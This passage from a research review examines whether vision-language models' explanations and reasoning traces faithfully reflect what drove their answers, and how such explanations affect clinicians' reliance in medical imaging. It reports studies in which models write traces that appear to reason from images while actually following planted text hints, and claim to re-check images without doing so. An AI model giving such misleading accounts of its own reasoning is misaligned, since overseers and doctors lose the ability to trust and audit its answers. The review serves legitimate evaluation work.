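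Some of the actual change is also unrelated to the missing input. When eight of the models had only the plot or only the poster, asking them for a self-report changed a median of about 60% of their genre lists, since adding or dropping one genre counts as a change. When the researchers used the same prompt before and after restoring the input, the median change for films in these models was still 60.6%, compared with a predicted 8.8%. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new evidence from general sensitivity to a different input. The results therefore show that the models predict their own behavior poorly, but show less about whether they understand which evidence matters.

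The size of the gap between predicted and actual change also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The standard prompt told models that repeating their answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence raised the median predicted change for films from 10.3% to 32.0% in the two models the researchers retested, compared with an actual change of 68.8%. Predictions were still usually too low across four alternative wordings. Actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 settings, equaled it in 8 and fell below it in 4.

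The models did better at identifying where the evidence was. In the driving task, people had marked the camera that supported each answer. When a model's account credited only one group of cameras, that group included the marked camera 97.3% of the time. Removing each group in turn and checking which one was enough to reproduce the answer identified the marked group 86.9% of the time. The model's account is useful to a driver who wants to know where to look, but it doesn't show that the model used that camera. A model can link a question about the left lane to a left camera without having relied on that camera for its answer.

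Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a similar problem in medicine. One model predicted from test results whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, and a separate language model wrote a report explaining each prediction. Kamalov hid some of the test results for 307 people who had taken every test. The reports' statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct in only 27% to 41% of cases. A program that checked each statement against the predictive model and sent errors back for correction raised this to 69% for open language models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. The improvement came from running the predictive model rather than from the language model's own ability to identify what the prediction depended on. The program also needed the hidden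 test results, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient who hadn't taken those tests.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write a reasoning trace, a series of steps before the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a trace can affect the answer. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, measured this effect in 18 models by cutting traces off at different points and asking for an answer at each. On math problems with diagrams, models trained to reason became more accurate as the researchers kept more of the trace, while models without such training changed little. But models often favored their final answer before the trace began or within its first few steps, and the rest of the trace mostly strengthened that choice.

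A reasoning trace that affects the answer may still leave out something the model relied on. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put a whole problem, including its wording, inside the image and added a text hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints consistently influenced the models. Models trained to reason were more likely to mention the hint, but they could also write long traces that appeared to work from the diagram when they were following the hint.

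One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace is to edit the trace. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) changed one clinical attribute in a medical model's own reasoning and found that whether the answer followed the change depended mainly on how and where the researchers inserted the altered text. An answer that follows edited reasoning may therefore reflect a tendency to go along with text in that position, rather than the role the reasoning originally played.

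Traces also contain statements about looking at the image, such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues tested whether models look again after such a sentence in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026). They let a model reason about one image, added a sentence like this, and replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. When the request to check came in a new user message instead, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%, so it could notice the change. The swap lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 48.3 points with reasoning training, but only 17.9 points without it.

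Images don't normally change halfway through an answer, so it is usually reasonable for a model to continue from its earlier notes. The researchers also inserted the sentence themselves. Still, the result means a reader can't take such a sentence as a sign that the model has checked its first reading of an X-ray.

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning traces that contradict what the model attended to. They tested 12 models on 3,000 pairs of photographs, edited to differ in an object's color, position or presence. Of these pairs, 2,000 had a single difference. They asked the models separately whether the two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o answered "yes" to both questions for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Some smaller models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs, but only because they missed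 the difference and consistently called the pictures the same.

The other 1,000 pairs had two to five differences, which the models had to count and then describe. GLM-4.5V did best, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. In some cases, a model's attention map should show whether its error began with attention to the wrong place. Lv and colleagues show examples in which attention missed the changed object, and others in which attention covered the object but the text described the wrong change. They call the second pattern "perception-reasoning dissociation" and interpret it as a model constructing a plausible explanation that overrides the evidence it attended to.

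The evidence doesn't support such a strong reading. A model can attend to a chair and misjudge its color, and its false description may still accurately reflect what it computed. The reasoning score also measures only whether the described differences exist, not whether they influenced the model. Lv and colleagues also note that GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences but 58.3% for reasoning, and they call this combination of high detection and low reasoning scores "seeing but lying". But the detection score measures only how close the model's count is to the true one, so a program that always answered "three" would score between 69% and 77% without seeing any pictures.

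Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, altered the text and chest X-rays given to six models and scored the models' explanations. On causal attribution, or whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer, proprietary models scored only 25.0% and open ones 1.4%, although some open models were as accurate as the proprietary ones. Cues added to the text shifted the explanations more than cues added to the image. When an explanation mentioned a cue, the rest of it wasn't necessarily grounded. A hospital that chose between these models by accuracy alone would miss the large difference in their explanations.

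### Whether explanations help predict a model's behavior

An explanation can be incomplete and still be informative. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a case that differed in one or two details, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is

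gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80.5%, for example, the gain is 10.5 of the 30 percentage points that separated the observer from perfect accuracy, or 35%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the observer less accurate. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was positive for every model, ranging from 11% to 37%.

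This is good evidence against dismissing written explanations altogether. It also partly answers an objection in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit these explanations because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8%, whereas the model's explanations gave 35.6%. Random variation therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the shortfall.

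However, most of this gain could have come from general reasoning about the case rather than from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, so the unrelated model's explanations gave about 90% of the benefit. Models' own explanations were still consistently better, which suggests some self-knowledge.

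Some explanations are also seriously misleading, which the averages don't show. In about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models, and up to 15% for the smallest, every observer that read the explanation made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The average gain also varies by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had also found that faithfulness depended on the model and dataset, and concluded that such explanations cannot generally be trusted.

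It is unclear how far the positive result extends to images. These tests gave the models every relevant fact in words, so the models didn't have to perceive anything. A vision-language model can also be wrong about whether the feature it cites is there, as with the racket's missing strings. And the gain is in predicting the model's answers, not in knowing whether they are right. An explanation that a model reports a pneumothorax whenever it finds a line near the ribs could predict its behavior perfectly, including every false alarm caused by a skin fold.

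## How explanations change the decisions of the people who see them

A doctor who knows what a model relied on still has to decide whether to accept its answer. The fifth premise of the argument for heatmaps is that people make good decisions based on what the heatmaps show. Researchers test this by giving people similar cases with and without explanations and comparing how many they get right.

### Appropriate reliance

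A person relies on a model appropriately if they accept its answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it independently. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so

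correct decisions = right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Three different explanations could each persuade doctors to accept 74 of its answers instead of 66, with very different results:

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
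| Explanation A | 60 | 14 | 74 | 66 |
| Explanation B | 58 | 16 | 74 | 62 |
| Explanation C | 64 | 10 | 74 | 74 |

All three explanations raise doctors' trust, measured by how often they accept an answer, by the same amount. But A leaves accuracy unchanged, B lowers it, and C raises it.

Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgment. A doctor who accepted every answer would be right 80 times, more often than with any explanation in the table. To find out whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, we need separate results for each.

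### Noticing that a model uses the wrong evidence

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognize a biased image classifier. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They received advice from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

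Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points alone and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points alone and by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The 95% interval for the benefit of heatmaps with the biased model runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect or offset more than half of the lost accuracy, but they clearly did not make the biased model safe to use.

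The heatmaps did show the improper evidence. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that its heatmap highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in patients over 80 as another example.

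The result may have been poor because each clinician had to infer a general fault from only three biased predictions, whereas the developers who found shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors looked at many images. A highlighted patch of fat also doesn't look absurd to someone who knows that heart failure is more common in overweight people. The clinicians would have had to realize that the model was treating the patient's weight as if it were a sign of heart failure on the X-ray.

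### How written explanations persuade

Kayser and colleagues compared heatmaps with written explanations for the same chest X-ray model. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with the model's suggested finding: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays.

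Across all the films, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But written explanations made people more willing to agree with the model. Participants who saw only the written explanation agreed with it 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions. This did most harm when the model's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, they were 6.2 points less accurate than participants who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

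Participants nevertheless ranked the model with written explanations highest and the one with heatmaps lowest. They estimated that the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose between these systems by asking doctors which they preferred would have picked the one that led to more over-reliance.

Written explanations had a similar effect on people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. A classifier's prediction was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. Each person saw the prediction alone or with one of three additions: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI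 vision-language model. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgments without AI:

| What people saw | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

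Most of the effect came from the prediction itself, and the heatmap added almost nothing. The written explanation strengthened the effect of both right and wrong predictions. It had the best overall result because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong, but the overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

If the effects in each column stay the same when the classifier's accuracy q changes, the written explanation changes people's accuracy by

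13.4q − 21.1(1 − q)

percentage points. This is positive only if q is above 61%. It beats the prediction alone only if q is above about 58%.

The relevant q is the model's accuracy on the kind of answer the person is looking at. On the ward described earlier, where 5% of films are positive, Lingshu would be right on about 76% of all films but on only 15% of its alarms. Persuasive explanations could therefore raise a doctor's overall accuracy on that ward while making false alarms harder to reject.

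In this study, GPT-4V received a classifier's prediction and wrote a reason for it, so its text had no direct connection to how the classifier had reached that prediction. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a standard warning sign of melanoma that a lay person could easily see in an irregular mole. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's explanations rarely cited signs that were absent but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. They acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

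### Expertise and the timing of advice

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care doctors, who named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

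This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also often did not follow right advice. AI raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis to about 33%, although the model was right on 80% of the images of the four main diseases. Even if every correct first diagnosis came with right advice, the doctors put the model's right answer first at most 41% of the time. Some of what Xu and colleagues call resilience may therefore be a general reluctance to follow advice, which is under-reliance when the advice is right.

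A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task better supports the explanation based on expertise, because a larger share of the students were right only when the model was right.

The doctors gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanations. The difference was 8.1 points but was not significant (p = 0.268), so the study doesn't show that doctors are better off without explanations. The doctors' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations (correlation 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This is useful because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

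People's decisions may also depend on whether they see the advice before forming their own opinion. In both experiments, half of the participants judged each image before seeing the prediction, and the other half saw the prediction first. Once both groups had the same information, they were about equally accurate. But seeing the prediction first increased the share of doctors who were right only when the model was right, by 19 percentage points among those who saw written explanations. In the 2025 version, the researchers wrote that this order led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. In the 2026 *Nature Medicine* abstract, as listed by Stanford University, they write only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay too close to the first answer seen.

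### When marking the image helped

The best evidence that showing a location can help comes from a study of brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians and trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The predictions were right in 80% of cases, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which summarizes the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

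The annotations reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved both accuracy and confidence, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. When the AI's advice was correct and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who was right 70% of the time without help would be right about 81% of the time with it. This improvement includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added.

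Gaube and colleagues also found that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This result depends partly on how often the model was right. It was right on 40 of the 50 predictions (80%), so readers had four times as many chances to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. A reader who rejected 15% of the right predictions and accepted 40% of the wrong ones would make six errors from under-reliance and four from over-reliance. Where most alarms are false, over-reliance could easily do more harm.

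An annotation can help even if it doesn't explain the model's answer. If it marks a small bleed that the reader has overlooked, the reader can look there and see the blood, whether or not the model relied on that spot. In such cases, the annotation's accuracy matters more than its faithfulness to what the model used.

Heatmaps have added less when researchers measured their effect separately from the prediction's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The difference between the two AI conditions was not significant.

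Some positive results come from experiments that could not have detected over-reliance. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors were most accurate when the AI's advice came with an annotation. But all the advice was correct, so anything that made the doctors more willing to follow it would have raised their accuracy.

Explanations also helped in a mammography experiment that included wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists – and make the error more persuasive* reports that the investigators secretly changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion. Explanations reduced automation bias when the advice came before the radiologist's own reading. They also made radiologists less likely to abandon a correct first reading after seeing wrong advice. This result supports the case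 for explanations because the benefit came from resisting errors, and it shows that explanations need not make experts more credulous.

### Whether the person can check the explanation

These results differ partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. A reader who knows what blood looks like on a scan can check an annotated bleed by looking at the marked spot. A "No" is harder to check because there is no spot to mark, so the reader has to search the whole scan. A patch of body fat is easy to see, but the reader can only recognize the error if they know why the patch is bad evidence for the diagnosis.

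Kayser and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, since an explanation can describe the image correctly without showing what the model used. The researchers then compared cases in which explanation quality matched the advice (good explanations of correct advice and poor explanations of wrong advice) with cases in which it did not.

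When good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor explanations accompanied wrong advice, participants who saw both a heatmap and a written explanation were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only the text, and 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only the heatmap. In one such case, the model wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation helped participants notice the error. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. In one of these cases, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and a good explanation persuaded participants to agree.

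Written explanations alone had neither effect clearly, which suggests that people found it harder to judge the answer by the quality of the text. Adding a heatmap may have helped by showing them where to check what the text described.

Checking can also be worse than accepting everything, because a person who checks will sometimes reject a right answer. If a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, checking improves on blind acceptance only if

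20 × (share of wrong answers rejected) > 80 × (share of right answers rejected).

The person must therefore reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, they must do so at more than 19 times the rate. As models become more accurate, an explanation has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones more reliably to be worth checking.

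Checking explanations also takes time. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 36.0 seconds per film without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Over 1,000 films, showing both would add about two hours of reading. On the brain scans, reading with correct advice and annotations took 1.8 seconds less than reading without AI, but the difference was not significant. A delay of a few seconds is small for a radiologist, but a driver may not have that long to check an explanation.

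### Radiologists with reasons from a vision-language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

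The step-by-step reasons raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and by 7.2 points compared with the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. To see whether this is right, we can look at how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's:

| Form of advice | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
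|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with a plain diagnosis. If they had been judging the diagnosis by its reasons, we would also expect incorrect step-by-step reasons to make them less likely to follow a right one, but this did not happen. The clearest finding is that a list of five diagnoses led to much more over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may discourage doctors from considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

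Part of the gain also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one extra case in 20. If about 90% of radiologists follow correct advice, that case could add up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step reasons remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was not significant when they kept only cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, but this also removed the cases where AI support made the most difference.

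An explanation would be especially valuable if it helped a person and a model together do better than either alone. That did not happen here, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but their overall accuracy stayed below 80%. These figures imply that at most about half of those rejections led to the right diagnosis. Because the question was open, radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had to find the right one.

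### What carries over to written answers about images

Research on classifiers found that people often fail to reject a model even when its explanations show that it relies on bad evidence. This probably applies to vision-language models too, because the effect depends on how clinicians respond to a highlighted region, which looks the same whichever kind of model produced the answer. Kayser and colleagues observed over-reliance caused by written explanations with a vision-language model, but the model was small and suggested one finding at a time.

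Spitzer and colleagues used a more capable model, but their case descriptions often stated what the images showed. In one case, the description mentioned a mass behind the right eye and numerous masses in the liver, and GPT-4's explanation repeated both. A radiologist could check that explanation against the description without looking at the image. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model misreads an image and gives a fluent explanation for its wrong reading.

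None of these experiments compared faithful explanations with equally convincing unfaithful ones. So we can't tell whether people benefit from learning what the model actually used, or only from accurate pointers and true statements about the image. The experiments also didn't let people ask the model follow-up questions, which could expose a weak explanation or produce a more persuasive one.

The participants also used the systems only briefly, and the models were often wrong. Where the researchers fixed the error rate, it was about 17% to 30%. Someone who uses a more accurate system every day will see fewer errors and may stop looking for them. Dr. Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

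## What evidence would justify relying on explanations in deployment

A hospital that buys a model with built-in explanations has to decide how much weight to give them. Some researchers would give the explanations almost no weight and rely on test results. Others would not allow high-stakes use of any model that has to be explained afterwards. Still others would count explanations as one piece of evidence among several.

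### Tested performance, interpretable design or a safety case

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that doctors already use treatments nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilizes mood. Evidence that patients improved justified these treatments, while plausible theories about how treatments work have often proved wrong. London concludes that preferring explainable models to more accurate ones could harm patients, and that developers should instead show that a system is accurate for a specific purpose.

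Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, add that a heatmap cannot justify trust in an answer about one patient. A heatmap shows only a location, so doctors tend to assume the model used whatever they would have looked for there themselves. Ghassemi et al. recommend thorough testing inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed, but still consider explanations useful for finding faults. The finding that clinicians followed a biased model despite its heatmaps gives their worry some support.

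But the comparison with aspirin has limits. Aspirin acts on body chemistry that is much the same in New York and Indiana, whereas Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier did worse in Indiana partly because it had exploited differences between its two original hospitals. Drug trials also measure how patients fare, while most tests of medical models compare answers with the labels on stored images. London could accept both points and ask for better tests. A harder objection to answer is that a test reveals only the faults its cases expose, whereas a heatmap might reveal a shortcut available at every test site.

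Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, rejects explanations produced after the fact. A simple explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, the user doesn't know which one. Rudin recommends models whose actual computation a person can follow. One example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offenses that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts.

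That example uses a table of facts that each mean something to a person. Nobody can write a short list of rules over pixels, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these choose from a fixed set of labels and don't write reports. Madsen and colleagues' interpretable language model works on text. Some vision-language models have a built-in component for marking image regions, but Sadanandan and Behzadan note that it is still unknown whether these models give more faithful explanations.

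A hospital can sometimes follow Rudin's advice by narrowing the task. If it mainly wants to detect pneumothorax, it could use software that outlines the collapsed lung and measures the gap between the lung and the chest wall. A doctor could check the outline against the X-ray, which is easier than checking a paragraph about the whole chest.

Explanations could serve as one piece of evidence in a safety case, an idea from engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. For instance, an explanation might support the claim that a model's pneumothorax answers do not depend on chest tubes, which untreated patients do not have.

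Several pieces of weak evidence can look stronger together than they are. Suppose a sensible heatmap, a sensible written reason and high confidence each double the odds that an answer is right. If they were independent, all three together would multiply the odds by eight. But they come from the same model, and if they always occur together, they only double the odds.

Using explanations within a safety case is the most defensible of these approaches for vision-language models, since nobody can follow their computation and tests cannot cover every case. But it works only if each claim about an explanation comes with a test that could show the claim is false.

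### Five requirements

The five premises of the argument for heatmaps show what to test. Two of them, that an observer can recognize proper evidence and that such evidence accompanies correct answers, can share a test because the explanation only needs to help the observer find errors. The remaining requirement comes from the hope that explanations will help in new settings.

| What the evidence must show | Study | Control | Result that would refute the claim |
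|---|---|---|---|
| Answers depend on the image | Swap each image for one with a different right answer | Swap it for one with the same right answer | Answers change about equally often |
| Explanations are faithful for the deployed model | Alter the regions ranked highest | Alter random regions of the same size | The effects are about equal |
| Explanations find errors that cheaper signals miss | Use them to choose answers for review | Choose the same number using confidence or agreement among samples | Adding explanations catches no more errors |
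| Users decide better, including when the model is wrong | Randomly assign users to see explanations | Show the answer alone, or with an explanation from another case | Decisions are no better, or wrong answers become harder to reject without enough benefit elsewhere |
| These results last | Repeat the tests at new sites and after updates | Test the previous version on the same cases | A result falls below a limit set in advance |

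Which of these five requirements apply depends on the use. A developer looking for shortcuts the model has learned can work with imperfect heatmaps. A hospital that cites heatmaps as a reason to deploy a model needs evidence of image dependence and faithfulness that holds at its own site. All five requirements apply when a doctor is supposed to accept an answer because of its explanation.

### Testing image dependence and faithfulness

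Choosing each replacement film by its correct answer avoids the ambiguity of random swaps. Suppose a model's answers change in 80% of swaps where the finding differs and in 10% of swaps where it is the same. The 70-point difference shows that the answers depend on the finding or on something that accompanies it. To rule out some of these alternatives, the researchers should match the films for hospital, scanner, patient age and sex, and visible equipment such as tubes.

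Tests of faithfulness have to use the exact model version, prompt and image processing that the hospital will use. A related model is not a good substitute. For example, Lingshu and the model it is based on gave very different results on pneumothorax.

The shifted boxes and varied fills in Sadanandan and Behzadan's audit are worth reusing. A copy of the deployed model, trained to rely on a known marker, would be a better control than their classifiers. If the test doesn't detect the copy's reliance on that marker, we can conclude little from a poor result for the deployed model. Researchers should also alter regions in groups to detect cases where several regions provide the same evidence.

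The results should include the number of cases in which the explanation beats a random comparison, as well as an average. On the VinDr-CXR films, the share of attention inside the radiologist's box exceeded a shuffled comparison in only 27% to 33% of cases. This measures overlap, not faithfulness, but a doctor could use the same kind of count to see how often altering the highlighted region affects the model's output more than altering a random one.

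### What an explanation has to add to cheaper signals

Suppose a hospital's model gives 10,000 answers, and 8% of them (800) are wrong. A reviewer looks at the explanations and flags 60% of the wrong answers (480) and 20% of the right ones (1,840). The hospital sends these 2,320 cases to people and accepts the other 7,680 answers, of which 320 (4.2%) are wrong. If the check were no better than chance, 8% of the accepted answers would be wrong, however many cases it flagged.

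In general, the error rate among accepted answers is

e(1 − s) ÷ [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)],

where e is the model's error rate, s is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and f is the share of right answers that it flags. The check in this example almost halves the error rate, but 4.2% may still be far too high. To reduce it to 1% while still flagging 20% of the right answers, the check would have to flag about 91% of the wrong ones.

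Reviewers of the flagged cases also make mistakes. If they correct 70% of the flagged errors and overturn 5% of the flagged right answers, they fix 336 errors and introduce 92, which leaves the hospital with 556 wrong answers instead of 800. If a chance-level check flagged the same number of cases, the same reviewers would leave about 777 wrong answers, a reduction of only about 23 after 2,320 reviews.

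The hospital could also choose cases for review without using explanations, for example by checking how much ten sampled answers agree. In Mann and colleagues' tests on questions about objects, this agreement had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81. The explanation-based check only flags or passes an answer, so its AUROC is the average of the share of errors it flags (0.60) and the share of right answers it passes (0.80), which is 0.70. The comparison is rough because Mann and colleagues' questions were not medical and graded scores usually give a higher AUROC than a single cutoff. Even so, it is not clear that the explanation-based check would be worth the resources it needs.

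A fair comparison holds the number of reviews constant. Suppose reviewers find 500 errors in 2,320 cases selected by agreement among samples, and 480 in the same number selected by explanations. The explanations may still be valuable if they lead reviewers to different errors, and a ranking that combines both methods raises the total to 560. If the combined ranking also leads to about 500, the explanations add nothing to what agreement already provides.

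Researchers can easily make such signals look better than they are. Mann and colleagues guarded against this by choosing each probe's settings on one set of answers and computing its final score on another, which they used only once. Another of their measures, which compares the model's internal score for the correct answer with its score for the best rival, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. But a hospital couldn't use this measure as a check, because computing it requires the correct answer, which the hospital doesn't have.

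The test also needs enough errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. With an 8% error rate, 1,000 cases would include about 80 errors, so a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the margin would be about 3 points.

### How many cases it takes to show that errors are rare

If a model makes errors independently at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If one error occurs, the test needs about 4,700 cases in total, and if two occur, about 6,300.

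Suppose a hospital wants to accept answers without review whenever the explanation looks sound, claiming that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these answers is wrong. To support that claim, it would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. If 4.2% of accepted answers were wrong, as in the example above, it would expect about 125 errors in that sample.

The 3,000 cases also have to be ones in which the error could occur. To show that a model misses fewer than 0.1% of pneumothoraces, researchers need 3,000 films that show one. On a ward where 5% of films are positive, they would have to collect about 60,000 films. Pooling cases from several hospitals helps only if the model behaves the same way in all of them. Ten hospitals with 300 error-free cases each would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall error rate, but the limit for any one hospital would be 1%.

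These numbers are a serious problem for anyone relying on tests alone to rule out rare errors. Explanations do not avoid the problem, because a hospital that uses them to decide which answers to accept needs just as many cases to show that errors among the accepted answers are rare.

### Trials with real users

A trial should recruit the people who will use the system and have them work under their usual time pressure. In earlier experiments, lay people, primary care doctors and radiologists responded differently to explanations, so results from one group may not hold for another.

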